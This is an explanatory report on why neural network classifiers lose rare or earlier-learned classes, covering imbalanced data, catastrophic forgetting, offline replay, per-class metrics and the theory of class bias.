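# Forgetting and class imbalance in neural networks trained on little data, and whether offline consolidation restores rare classes

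## Three ways a classifier loses a class

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and a network trained on scarce or imbalanced data often recognises a few classes well and almost never predicts the others. A related failure is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of accuracy on earlier classes when a network trains on new ones. The brain reactivates patterns of past activity during sleep, which seems to stabilise memories. Some researchers have borrowed this idea to reduce forgetting, adding an offline phase to training that reorganises the network's weights without any new data. Most tests of such phases concern forgetting, and far fewer concern classes that were rare from the start.

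### How a classifier learns

The usual first example is MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. According to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the test digits come from different people than the training digits, so a good test score means the network can read unfamiliar handwriting.

A network for MNIST takes in 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds the results and a constant called the bias. Units in every layer but the last then apply a simple nonlinear function to this sum. The last layer has ten units, one per digit. Their sums are called logits, and the digit with the highest logit is the network's answer.

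Training changes only the weights and biases. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* works through an example with the classes cat, chicken and dog. For a picture with logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, the softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. It is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog.

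Training uses the slope of the loss with respect to each logit to lower the loss. That slope is the predicted probability minus the target (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest). For a chicken picture the slopes are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10, so a training step raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two. Every chicken picture therefore also makes the network slightly less likely to predict cat or dog, which matters a good deal when chickens are common and cats are rare.

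An algorithm called backpropagation carries these slopes back through the layers and works out one for every weight. Stochastic gradient descent then takes a small random batch of images, averages their slopes, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch. Strictly, the name applies only to batches of a single image, but most people use it for larger ones too. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 images in batches of 50 make an epoch of 20 steps.

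### Three training sets from the same digits

A network can fail to recognize a digit because it has too few training images overall, because it has too few of that digit, or because it learns the digits one after another. Writers often conflate these conditions. The table shows an example training set for each. The numbers for limited data and class imbalance are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Digits 0 to 7 | Digit 8 | Digit 9 |
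|---|---|---|---|
| Full MNIST | about 6,000 each | about 6,000 | about 6,000 |
| Limited data | 60 each | 60 | 60 |
| Class imbalance | 6,000 each | 60 | 6,000 |
| Sequential training, last stage | none | about 6,000 | about 6,000 |

With limited data, every class has few examples. The class prior, the share of the training set that belongs to a class, stays at one tenth for every digit, so no digit outnumbers another. But a network with two hidden layers of 400 units, an ordinary size for MNIST, has about 478,000 weights and biases, and a great many settings of them fit the 600 training images yet disagree about new ones. Which digits the network classifies badly depends partly on which digits look alike and partly on which images happen to be in the sample.

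Class imbalance leaves particular classes with few examples. In the table, the 8s make up 60 of 54,060 images, a prior of 0.11%, and only about 13% of batches of 128 contain an 8. A network that never predicted an 8 would still be right on 99.9% of its training images, and it would score about 90% on the MNIST test set, where the digits are roughly equal in number. Each of the other digits has about 100 times as many training images as the 8s, but the ratio can be much steeper. Google's illustration of class imbalance has a million examples of one class and 200 of another.

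Sequential training presents the classes in stages. In split MNIST, the network trains on 0s and 1s, then on 2s and 3s, and so on up to 8s and 9s. Its output layer has all ten units from the start, as *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2019) describes. Each stage is balanced between its two digits, but for a network that must choose among all ten, the last stage is an extreme case of class imbalance because the prior of digits 0 to 7 is zero. A standard remedy for imbalance is to give examples of rare classes more weight in the loss, but that cannot help here because the last stage has no examples of the old digits.

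Forgetting was nearly total in the split MNIST experiment in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019). The network had two hidden layers of 400 units and trained on 2,000 batches of 128 images per stage. Average accuracy at the end, over 20 runs, was 19.90%, about what a network scores if it gets only the 8s and 9s right. The same network reached 97.94% when it trained on the data of all stages so far, so it was big enough to learn ten digits, and the loss came from the order of the data.

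This setting, in which classes arrive in groups and the network must tell all of them apart at the end, is called class-incremental learning. Van de Ven and Tolias also tried an easier version, with separate output units for each pair of digits and information at test time about which pair the image came from. Plain sequential training scored 87.19% in that version, so much of the difficulty is in comparing digits from different stages. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, likewise say that the hard part of class-incremental learning is discriminating between classes that never appear together in training.

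Two other datasets recur in this literature. Fashion-MNIST keeps the format of MNIST but shows ten categories of clothing, from T-shirts to ankle boots. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, also in ten classes. Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, split all three datasets into five stages of two classes. In their experiments, networks that trained on all ten classes at once reached about 98% on MNIST, 88% on Fashion-MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10. Those accuracies are the ceilings for judging any recovery. *Information-Theoretic Dual Memory System for Continual Learning* (2025) divides CIFAR-10 into the same five stages.

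### Where the idea of forgetting came from

Forgetting in neural networks first drew attention in psychology, where researchers used small networks as models of human memory. They knew that new learning would change existing weights. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors supposed in 1986 that these many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older knowledge.

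Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that a neural network can forget what it has learned when it is trained on something new. They trained a network on the 17 sums of single digits that include a 1, such as 1+1 and 9+1, and then on the 17 that include a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within one to five training trials on the second. After five more trials they were down to 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none right. People who memorise one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also lose the first list, but gradually, and this contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to call the network's forgetting "catastrophic".

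Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another. He tried several fixes, including starting the network with some prior knowledge, but none solved the problem.

Both papers attributed the problem to the network storing everything it has learned in one set of weights. This sharing also allows the network to generalise, so it is hard to give up. Several of the early remedies that French reviews tried to reduce it, for instance by keeping only a few hidden units active for each input so that different items would overlap less, but they tended to make generalisation worse.

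In an early study, Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network often quickly relearned what it had apparently forgotten. Too little of the old knowledge remained in the weights for the network to give right answers, but enough remained to speed up relearning. French cautions that later work also found deeper forgetting, so quick recovery of a lost class is common but not guaranteed.

In 1995 Anthony Robins examined rehearsal, the remedy that most later work builds on, in which the network keeps training on some of the old items while it learns the new ones. For cases where nobody has kept the old items, Robins proposed pseudorehearsal. Before the new training starts, one feeds random patterns into the network, records the outputs, and adds these input-output pairs to the training data. Although the patterns are random, training on them helps preserve the network's old behaviour at many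 scattered points while the new items change the weights. Van de Ven and colleagues judge that this works reasonably well on simple problems, but that harder ones need inputs that resemble the old data. Robins also related both procedures to theories of how sleep consolidates memory.

### Replay, and what makes it offline

Present-day replay methods differ mainly in what they feed back into the network.

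- **Stored examples.** The method keeps a sample of old images with their labels and trains on them again. Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Replay in Deep Learning*, describe this as the most common kind. Some versions keep the activity of a hidden layer in place of the images, which is closer to what the brain replays. Storage limits or privacy can rule the approach out.
- **Generated examples.** A second network learns to produce images like the old ones, and an earlier copy of the classifier usually labels them. Pseudorehearsal is the ancestor of this family, with random patterns in the place of realistic images. Good generators are hard to train when the images are complex or arrive in stages.
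- **Noise-driven activity.** The method keeps no examples and builds no generator. Random input sets the trained network's units firing, and a local rule changes each weight according to the activity of the two units it connects. In Sleep Replay Consolidation (SRC), the method of Tadros and colleagues, the only thing left over from the old data is the average brightness of each pixel.

Pseudorehearsal and SRC both start from random input. Pseudorehearsal assigns a target output to each random pattern and trains the network towards it with ordinary backpropagation. SRC has no targets or loss, so whatever it replays must come from the weights.

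Most replay of stored or generated examples mixes old images with new ones during training, and the network minimises a combined loss, so the replay is not offline. Van de Ven and Tolias, for example, weighted the two parts by the number of stages so far, so in the fifth stage the replayed images counted for four fifths of the loss. An offline phase leaves out the new data. With stored examples, it is a further round of training on the stored set alone after the main training has ended, typically with equal numbers from each class. Generated examples can be used in the same way without any real images during the phase, though the generator had to learn from real images earlier. SRC is designed to be offline, and Tadros and colleagues stress that it can run after ordinary training has finished, even if nobody planned for it.

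Van de Ven and Tolias use "offline" to mean the baseline in which the network trains on all the data together, not a phase after training.

### The question

Once a network has lost a class, can an offline phase restore it, and how much accuracy would the network lose on the other classes? The network assigns each image to only one class, so any change that makes it predict "8" more often will recover some real 8s and will probably also mislabel some 3s as 8s.

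Whether an offline phase helps probably depends on why the network fails on a class. A network that learned to recognise 0s and then trained on 8s and 9s may retain some knowledge of 0s. In a toy experiment with four small patterns, Tadros and colleagues found that the weights still resembled those from the first task after the network had stopped classifying it correctly. A network that trained on only sixty 8s never recognised them well. Noise adds no information about how 8s are written, and a generator trained on the same sixty images would also have too few 8s to learn from. An offline phase could still help if the network's hidden layers already separate 8s from other digits and only the output layer is biased against them. If the hidden layers never learned what an 8 looks like, there is nothing to restore, and the network needs more 8s to train on.

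## What per-class accuracy and confusion matrices show

A single accuracy figure cannot show whether an offline phase restored accuracy on the 8s, or how much accuracy the network lost on the 3s. This requires knowing how many test images of each class the network labelled correctly and which labels it gave to the rest. A confusion matrix is a table of these counts, with a row for each true class, a column for each predicted class, and the correct answers on the diagonal.

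Suppose a network has to tell apart three classes, A, B and C, and C was rare in training. The test set has 100 images of each class, and the (invented) results are as follows.

| True class | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 5 | 95 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 163 | 117 | 20 | 300 |

Let n(i, j) be the number of images of class i that the network labels j, N the number of test images and K the number of classes. The usual measures are simple ratios.

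| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | sum of all n(i, i) ÷ N | 71% |
| Per-class accuracy, or recall | n(i, i) ÷ total of row i | A 98%, B 95%, C 20% |
| Precision | n(i, i) ÷ total of column i | A 60%, B 81%, C 100% |
| Share of predictions | total of column i ÷ N | A 54%, B 39%, C 7% |
| Balanced accuracy | sum of the per-class accuracies ÷ K | 71% |

Per-class accuracy for C is the fraction of C images that the network labels C. Precision is the fraction of images labelled C that really are Cs. The two can differ widely. This network mislabels four Cs in five, but every image it labels C is a C.

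*Learning Optimal Fair Scoring Systems for Multi-Class Classification* (2023) puts true classes in the rows of the confusion matrix, as this report does. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts predictions in the rows, so it helps to check the axes of a published matrix before reading it.

### How averages hide a lost class

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of classes in the test set. If the same network were tested on 1,000 As, 1,000 Bs and 10 Cs, with the same accuracy on each class as before, it would get 1,932 of 2,010 images right, or 96.1%. If it got every C wrong, it would still score 96.0%. *Distilling Long-tailed Datasets* (2024) uses a version of CIFAR-10 with 11,203 training images, from 5,000 of the most common class down to 25 of the rarest. A model that gave every image the most common label would score 44.6% on a test set with that mix, but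 10% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, which has the same number of images in each class.

Balanced accuracy removes this dependence. Opitz, who calls it macro recall, proves that it stays the same however many test images each class has, as long as the share of each class's images that get each label doesn't change. In the example it is 71% on both test sets. Precision does depend on the mix of classes. A's precision is 60% on the even test set and 95% on the uneven one, because the uneven one has hardly any Cs to mislabel as A. Precision is therefore comparable only between networks tested on the same mix.

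But balanced accuracy is still an average, so a network that got 71% on each of the three classes would score the same as this one. The split MNIST result of 19.90% is ambiguous in the same way, since it could describe a network that recognises two digits perfectly or one that is bad at all ten. *No One Left Behind* (2023) objects to mean accuracy because a class can fall almost to zero while barely lowering the mean. It also objects to the common practice of sorting classes into three groups by number of training images and reporting each group's average, because high accuracy on easy classes can hide lost ones in the same group. It recommends the harmonic mean of the per-class accuracies (K divided by the sum of their reciprocals), which small values pull down sharply. The harmonic mean is 42% for the example network and 71% for the network that gets 71% on every class. With only ten classes,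 it is simpler to print all ten accuracies.

### Reading the pattern of errors

Two networks with the same per-class accuracies can make different mistakes, and the off-diagonal cells of the confusion matrix help to show why accuracy on a class is low.

In the example, the network labels 163 images A, although only 100 are. Of the 65 it wrongly labels A, 60 are Cs, but it labels no A as C. A bias towards common classes would produce this pattern. In the extreme case, the network gives every image the same label, so they all fall in one column of the matrix.

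Networks confuse similar-looking classes in both directions. Cats and dogs are the standard example in CIFAR-10, where networks classify many cats as dogs and many dogs as cats. These errors can roughly cancel, so neither class's column total in the confusion matrix has to be much too large. Predicting "cat" more often would correct some cats but misclassify more dogs, so reducing both errors requires features that separate the two animals better.

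After sequential training, a network mostly predicts the newest classes. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) includes a confusion matrix on split MNIST for online elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier stages. Accuracy is nearly zero on the digits of the first four stages and high only on the last pair. With more classes, the predictions fill a band of columns in the matrix instead of two. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) found a strong bias towards the newest 20 classes after a network had learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in five steps.

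Replaying old images during training reduces a network's tendency to predict the newest classes too often, but does not eliminate it. In *Inclusive Training Separation and Implicit Knowledge Interaction for Balanced Online Class-Incremental Learning* (Wen, Heinis and Choi, 2025), a network learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, with deer and airplane last, and kept a store of 1,000 images to replay. The test set had 1,000 images of each class, so deer and airplane should have received 2,000 of the 10,000 predictions, but they received 2,932. Of the 1,351 images that the network labelled airplane, only 748 were airplanes.

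Wen and colleagues then trained the network with two output layers, one mainly for new images and one for stored images. Predictions of deer and airplane fell to 2,404. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 35.2% on cats and from 29.9% to 43.2% on dogs, but the average over all ten classes rose only from 58.2% to 58.8%. Losses on the newest classes, 18 points on airplanes and 2 on deer, offset most of the combined gain of about 24 points on cats and dogs. The change may well be worthwhile, since accuracy on the worst class is now much higher, but the cat and dog figures alone would have overstated the improvement. The network's mistakes on cats also became more sensible. It labelled 118 cats as frogs, down from 205, and confused more of them with dogs.

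In the experiments in the survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020), one method for correcting the bias towards recent classes seemed to overcorrect and favour older ones.

### Measuring how much a class has lost

For a class that the network once knew, the natural yardstick is its own earlier accuracy. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, define the forgetting of a class as

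forgetting = (accuracy when first learned − accuracy now) ÷ accuracy when first learned.

A class whose accuracy has fallen from 80% to 20% scores 0.75. Complete forgetting scores 1, no change scores 0, and accuracy above its initial level gives a negative score. Because the drop is divided by the initial accuracy, a fall from 80% to 40% counts the same as a fall from 40% to 20%. Wen and colleagues use a more common variant, which subtracts the current accuracy on a whole stage from the best earlier accuracy on it, without dividing. Tamajo and colleagues need a score for each class because they find that some classes are forgotten far more than others even when each has the same number of stored examples.

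The measure can overstate forgetting because the first accuracy usually comes from an easier test. In split MNIST, the network first has to tell 0s only from 1s, but by the end it has to tell them from nine other digits. Some of the fall would therefore occur even in a network trained on all the digits at once. The measure is also of little use for a class that was rare from the start. If the network never got more than 5% of the 8s right, there was almost nothing to forget, and if it got none right, the formula divides by zero. For rare classes, a better comparison is the accuracy of the same network trained on full, balanced data.

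### Judging a claimed recovery

Suppose an offline phase raises accuracy on class C from 20% to 60%. Here are two invented outcomes on the test set of 100 images per class.

| | Before | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on A | 98% | 96% | 70% |
| Accuracy on B | 95% | 94% | 74% |
| Accuracy on C | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Images labelled C | 20 | 64 | 110 |
| Precision of C | 100% | 94% | 55% |
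| Balanced accuracy | 71% | 83% | 68% |

These outcomes are equally good if judged only by accuracy on C. In outcome 2, however, the network labels 110 images C, is wrong about 50 of them, and is worse overall than before. One class's accuracy is easy to raise, since even a network that labelled a random 60% of all images C would get 60% of the Cs right, with a precision of 33%.

Outcome 1 is a real improvement for anyone using the network, but it does not prove that the offline phase taught the network anything about C. Adding a constant to the logit for C makes the network predict C more often, with no other change. That alone could produce outcome 1 if the hidden layers already separated Cs from the other classes, and would produce something like outcome 2 if they did not. A fair test of an offline phase therefore also raises the C logit in the original network until it too gets 60% of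 the Cs right, then compares the two networks' accuracies on A and B. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, in medical risk models, moving the decision threshold can often provide the extra detections that people seek by retraining on rebalanced data.

A threshold-free measure is a more direct way to answer the question, and the most common is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC AUC. The AUC for C is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image of C a higher score for C than a randomly chosen image of another class. It is 1 if every image of C outranks every other image and 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance. Adding a constant to the logit for C changes how often the network answers C, but it doesn't change the order of the images, so the AUC for C stays the same. If the AUC for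 C is the same before and after an offline phase, the phase has probably only shifted the balance of predictions. If it has risen, the network has become better at telling C from other classes.

For more than two classes, *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2017) calculates one AUC for each class against all the rest and averages them. The paper's network for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, had an AUC of 99.50 out of 100 but misclassified more than a third of the test images. A high AUC therefore does not mean that a class has recovered, so it needs to be read alongside per-class accuracy and precision.

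Chance can also produce an apparent recovery. If the true accuracy on a class is p and the test set has n images of it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 20% on 100 images that is 4 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 12% to 28%. MNIST has about 1,000 test images per digit, so the error falls to 1.3 points. With 10 images it is 13 points, which makes the measured accuracy nearly meaningless. Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because images that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

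Results also vary by chance between training runs. A random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the images, and in experiments on small samples it often determines which images the network sees. When Buda and colleagues trained three networks on heavily imbalanced versions of ImageNet, discarding images from the common classes to balance them, the AUCs were 88.35, 84.08 and 83.74. On MNIST they repeated every setting 50 times and redrew the rare digits each time. On CIFAR-10 the rare classes were always the same, which matters because a method that improves accuracy on airplanes may not improve it on cats.

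A more serious flaw in the CIFAR-10 experiments is that Buda and colleagues trained each method eight times, with four learning rates and two repeats of each, and kept the run with the best score on the test set. If eight runs differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will on average be nearly 3 points above the mean. The same bias arises when researchers try many settings of an offline phase and report the highest rare-class accuracy. Researchers should choose the settings on separate images and use the test images only once, at the end.

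Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026) set a good example in *Beyond Class Marginals*, which compares ways of scheduling replayed images. They chose their method and settings in separate validation runs, then trained with ten paired seeds and reported the average difference with a 95% confidence interval. Both methods in a pair start from the same seed, which cancels some of the random variation. This allowed them to detect gains of 0.72 to 1.67 points in average accuracy. A claim about one rare class needs the same care for every class in the matrix, including those that did not improve. The published matrices from before and after a sleep phase, for networks trained on 3% of the data, can be checked in the same way.

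## Theory: why few and uneven examples favour the common classes

When a network forgets a rare class, it misclassifies most of that class's images as common classes. This is partly due to the cross-entropy loss, as a few lines of algebra show.

### The push on each logit

Write z(k) for the logit of class k and p(k) for the probability that softmax computes from it. For an image whose true class is y, the loss is

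−log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σ exp z(j), with the sum running over all classes j.

Raising z(k) slightly changes the second term at the rate p(k). It changes the first term at the rate −1 if k is the true class, and not at all otherwise. This is the slope from the chicken example, the predicted probability minus the target. Adding it up over the training set gives

slope for class k = (sum of p(k) over all images) − (number of images of class k).

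The sum is the expected number of images with label k if we drew each image's label at random from the network's probabilities. Gradient descent lowers a class's logit when its expected count is above its true count and raises the logit when the expected count is below it.

A training set with 600 images of each digit except 8, which has 60, contains 5,460 images. If the network starts by giving every digit a probability of 0.1 on every image, the expected count for each class is 546.

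| | Images | Expected count | Total push on the logit | Log of the class prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each common digit | 600 | 546 | up 54 | −2.21 |
| Digit 8 | 60 | 546 | down 486 | −4.51 |

The pushes stop when the expected counts equal the true counts. A network that gave every image the same answer would do best by outputting the class priors, about 11% for each common digit and 1.1% for the 8. Its logits would be the logs of those priors, so the logit for the 8 would be lower than every other digit's by log 10, or 2.3. The loss would fall only from 2.30 to 2.23.

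Real networks seem to pass through this stage. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that deep linear networks with bias terms learn the average label first and only then begin to use the input. The proof covers squared error, where the best constant output is the class priors, not their logs. The researchers also saw this early phase in convolutional networks trained on tasks built from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in people who learned a similar task over three days.

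Even a network that has learned to use the image favours the common classes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given an image is proportional to how typical the image is of that class, multiplied by the class prior. Suppose a smudged digit is five times as typical of an 8 as of a 3, but 3s are ten times as common in the training set. A perfectly trained network then gives odds of two to one that the digit is a 3. Those odds are correct if the test images have the same class mix as the training images. On a balanced test set, they make the network misclassify 8s that it could have got right, and subtracting the log prior from each logit corrects the error. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) credits this remedy, logit adjustment, to Menon and colleagues. It works only if the network's unadjusted probabilities match the training distribution, a condition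 that *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the calibration assumption.

A handicap of 2.3 changes the answer only for images where the evidence for an 8 is weaker than ten to one, so the network should still recognise a clear 8. The log prior therefore cannot by itself explain a network that almost never predicts an 8, unless the hidden layers provide little evidence about 8s.

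Some networks use a separate yes/no loss for each output instead of softmax. The output for 8 then gets 60 positive examples and 5,400 negative ones, while each common digit's output gets 600 and 4,860. If every output starts at a probability of 0.5, its expected count of positives is 2,730, so the first downward push is 2,670 for the 8 and 2,130 for each common digit. The best constant logits are −4.5 for the 8 and −2.1 for each common digit, so the gap is about 2.4, close to the gap under softmax. Unlike with softmax, every output falls at first, even on balanced data.

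### Before the first training step

The calculation began with equal probabilities, but many untrained networks give very unequal ones. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) passed the dog and cat images of CIFAR-10 through small convolutional networks with random weights in *Initial Guessing Bias*. One design, with tanh units and average pooling, usually labelled about half the images "dog". Another used ReLU units, which output zero when their input sum is negative, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. It usually labelled nearly all the images "dog" or nearly all of them "cat", depending on the random weights.

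ReLU outputs are never negative, so each hidden unit has a positive average over the images. The random weights into an output unit combine these averages into a constant that differs between outputs. If the constants are far apart compared with how much the outputs vary across images, the network predicts the same class for almost every image. Max pooling and depth both strengthen this effect, although depth does not create it.

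This bias limits accuracy on a balanced test set. If a network assigns a share G of the test examples to one of K classes, its accuracy is at most 1 − (G − 1/K). A ten-class network that assigns half of all images to one class cannot exceed 60% accuracy.

Training removes the bias, but Francazi and colleagues found that this takes longer when the bias is stronger. Suppose the digit network starts out almost certain that every image is a 3. The 3 logit then gets a total push of 4,860 downwards, while the logit of each other common digit gets 600 upwards and the 8 logit gets only 60, so the 8 is the last to benefit from the correction.

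Even when a small dataset is balanced, a network trained on it for only a few steps may neglect some classes merely because of its random initialization. If the neglected classes change with the random seed while the images stay the same, the data are probably not the cause. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) found that accuracy rose more evenly across classes from a neutral initialization than from a biased one. The loss function matters as well. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, found that two losses designed to tolerate mislabelled images can fail to steer training when the initial bias is strong.

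### The early fall and the slow recovery

When a network trains on imbalanced data, its accuracy on a rare class often falls before it rises. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, trained a network on two classes with an imbalance of 60 to 1. Within the first epoch, recall on the common class rose to 1 and recall on the rare class fell to 0.

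Their explanation is geometric. Each class has its own loss and its own gradient, and a training step follows the sum of the two. For small steps, the rare class's loss falls only if

1 + C cos α > 0,

where C is the length of the common class's gradient divided by the length of the rare class's gradient, and α is the angle between them. If the lengths are equal, the condition holds at any angle short of 180 degrees. If C is 10, the angle has to be below about 96 degrees, and if C is 60, below about 91. At the start of training C is roughly the imbalance ratio. The two classes also tend to conflict then, because every common image pushes the rare logit down. The rare class's loss therefore rises until the common class's gradient has shrunk.

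As a test, they rescaled the two gradients to equal length. With the whole training set in every step, the drop disappeared, and after about 200 epochs the rescaled version had passed the best result plain gradient descent reached in 3,500. With small batches rescaling was not enough, because a few rare images give a poor estimate of the gradient's direction. In the digit example, a batch of 128 contains on average 14 images of each common digit and 1.4 of the 8, so the estimate for the 8 is about three times as noisy. Putting equal numbers of each class in every batch removed the drop there too.

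They also found that C matches the ratio of image counts only early in training. Even a class with plenty of images can have small or conflicting gradients if it is hard, so counts alone do not determine which class is learned poorly.

The recovery is slow because a rare class contributes little to each step. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) worked this out in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* for a simplified case in which all images of a class are identical and classes share no inputs. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on a class falls as 1 ÷ (class prior × training time). In the digit example, the 8s would take ten times as long as any other digit to reach the same loss.

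One experiment used a version of MNIST in which half the images belonged to the ten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and half to about 10,000 artificial classes, with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the artificial classes, even though every step used the whole dataset and so included every rare class.

Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, made progress on both halves. Kunstner and colleagues proved for their simple case that a related method, which uses only the sign of each gradient, learns all classes at the same rate. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) extended the analysis to class frequencies that follow a power law. Sign-based steps coped better than gradient descent with large numbers of classes only when frequencies fell off no faster than Zipf's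 law, under which the tenth most common class is a tenth as common as the first. Kunstner and colleagues also measured mainly training loss, and a network can fit the few training images of a rare class but fail to recognise new ones.

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights a network reaches when trained on the majority alone with those it reaches on all the data. On a small image task with a minority share of about 3%, the two sets of weights differed by only 0.6% of their overall size. Yet a ResNet-18 that started from the majority-only weights needed 469 more epochs on average to reach the second set. The gradients in that region are tiny, so training can look finished when the network has learned almost nothing about the minority.

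This suggests a control for any claim that an offline phase recovers missing classes. A class that is missing after 20 epochs might appear after 200 with ordinary training alone, so the offline phase should have to outperform a comparable amount of extra training.

### Minority collapse

When there are several rare classes, long training can also make matters worse in another way. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) studies a simplified network that keeps only the output layer. The optimiser freely chooses the last hidden layer's activity for each training image, subject to a limit on its average size. This limit stands in for weight decay, a routine penalty that keeps weights small.

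In the best solution on balanced data, all images of a class produce the same hidden activity. The activities of different classes point as far apart as possible, about 96 degrees for ten classes, and the output weights of each class point the same way as its activity. Earlier experiments had found this pattern, known as neural collapse, in real networks after long training.

Imbalance breaks the symmetry. Fang and colleagues gave some classes R times as many images as the others and solved the model numerically. As R grew, the output weights of the rare classes turned towards one another, and at a finite value of R they became identical. From that point, every rare class gets the same logit for any given image, so the network cannot tell one rare class from another even on its training set. This happens because the rare classes contribute so little to the loss that almost all of the limited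 weight goes to separating the common ones. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. They prove that the weights merge only in the limit as R goes to infinity, but according to *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026), Hong and Ling have since derived the exact threshold.

Fang and colleagues then trained standard networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, with three, five or seven common classes out of ten. In each case, the angles between the rare classes' weights shrank to zero when the imbalance was high enough. In another experiment, they kept the rare classes at five or six images each and added images only to the common ones. Test accuracy on the rare classes had fallen by the time the common classes had 1,000 times as many images.

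*Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) extends the result to contrastive learning, which trains the hidden layers directly to place images of the same class close together. If the rare classes are rare enough, the best solution puts them all at a single point, opposite the common class. The rare classes then merge in the hidden representation as well as in the output weights.

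Minority collapse needs at least two rare classes. In the digit example, only the 8 is rare, so its weights have no other rare class's weights to merge with. In a network that has lost three or four classes, raising all their logits by the same amount would recover their images from the common classes but could not sort those images among the rare classes.

### Biased decisions and missing information

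A network that misclassifies 8s may need only an offset to its logits, or it may have been trained on too few 8s for any offset to help.

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, found the boundary between the two situations for a linear classifier with two classes. Each class is a round cloud of points in a space with d dimensions. Let m be the number of rare training examples and s the squared distance from each cloud's centre to the midpoint between them, measured in units of the spread within a cloud. When d is very large, there are three possible outcomes.

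| Size of d/m | Ordinary classifier | After shifting the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Well below s | Almost no errors on either class | Shift unnecessary |
| Between s and s² | Nearly every rare example wrong | Almost no errors on either class |
| Well above s² | No better than guessing | Still no better than guessing |

The theorem holds in the limit, so these numbers are only a rough illustration. With 10,000 dimensions and s = 10, the ordinary classifier would work with well over 1,000 rare examples. Between about 100 and 1,000, it would miss the rare class almost completely, but a single offset would fix this. Well below 100, no offset would help. More examples of the common class would not help either, because the threshold depends on the number of rare examples.

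The middle row is the encouraging one for simple repairs. Accuracy on the rare class rises from about 0% to about 100% when only the constant changes and the weights that determine the direction of the decision boundary stay exactly the same.

You can't tell from training accuracy which row applies. In one simulation, Lyu and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 points in 4,000 dimensions, 15% of them from the rare class, and it separated the training points perfectly. But more than half of the rare points lay exactly at the minimum distance from the boundary that the classifier allowed. They were on the correct side only because the boundary had been fitted to those particular points, and new rare points often fell on the wrong side. The same pattern appeared when they trained a classifier to tell deer from dogs using a pretrained network's features for 555 images, 10% of them deer.

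Deeper networks show similar behaviour. Ismail (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, tracked each class during training and found that networks underfit the rare classes early and fitted them later, but with representations that did not generalise to test images. *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2022) attributes this poor generalisation to sparse sampling, since a few images cover only part of the variety within a class. The log-prior offset assumes that rare classes look the same in training and testing. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) found that this assumption fails after full retraining on few examples, because the test images of rare classes remain scattered.

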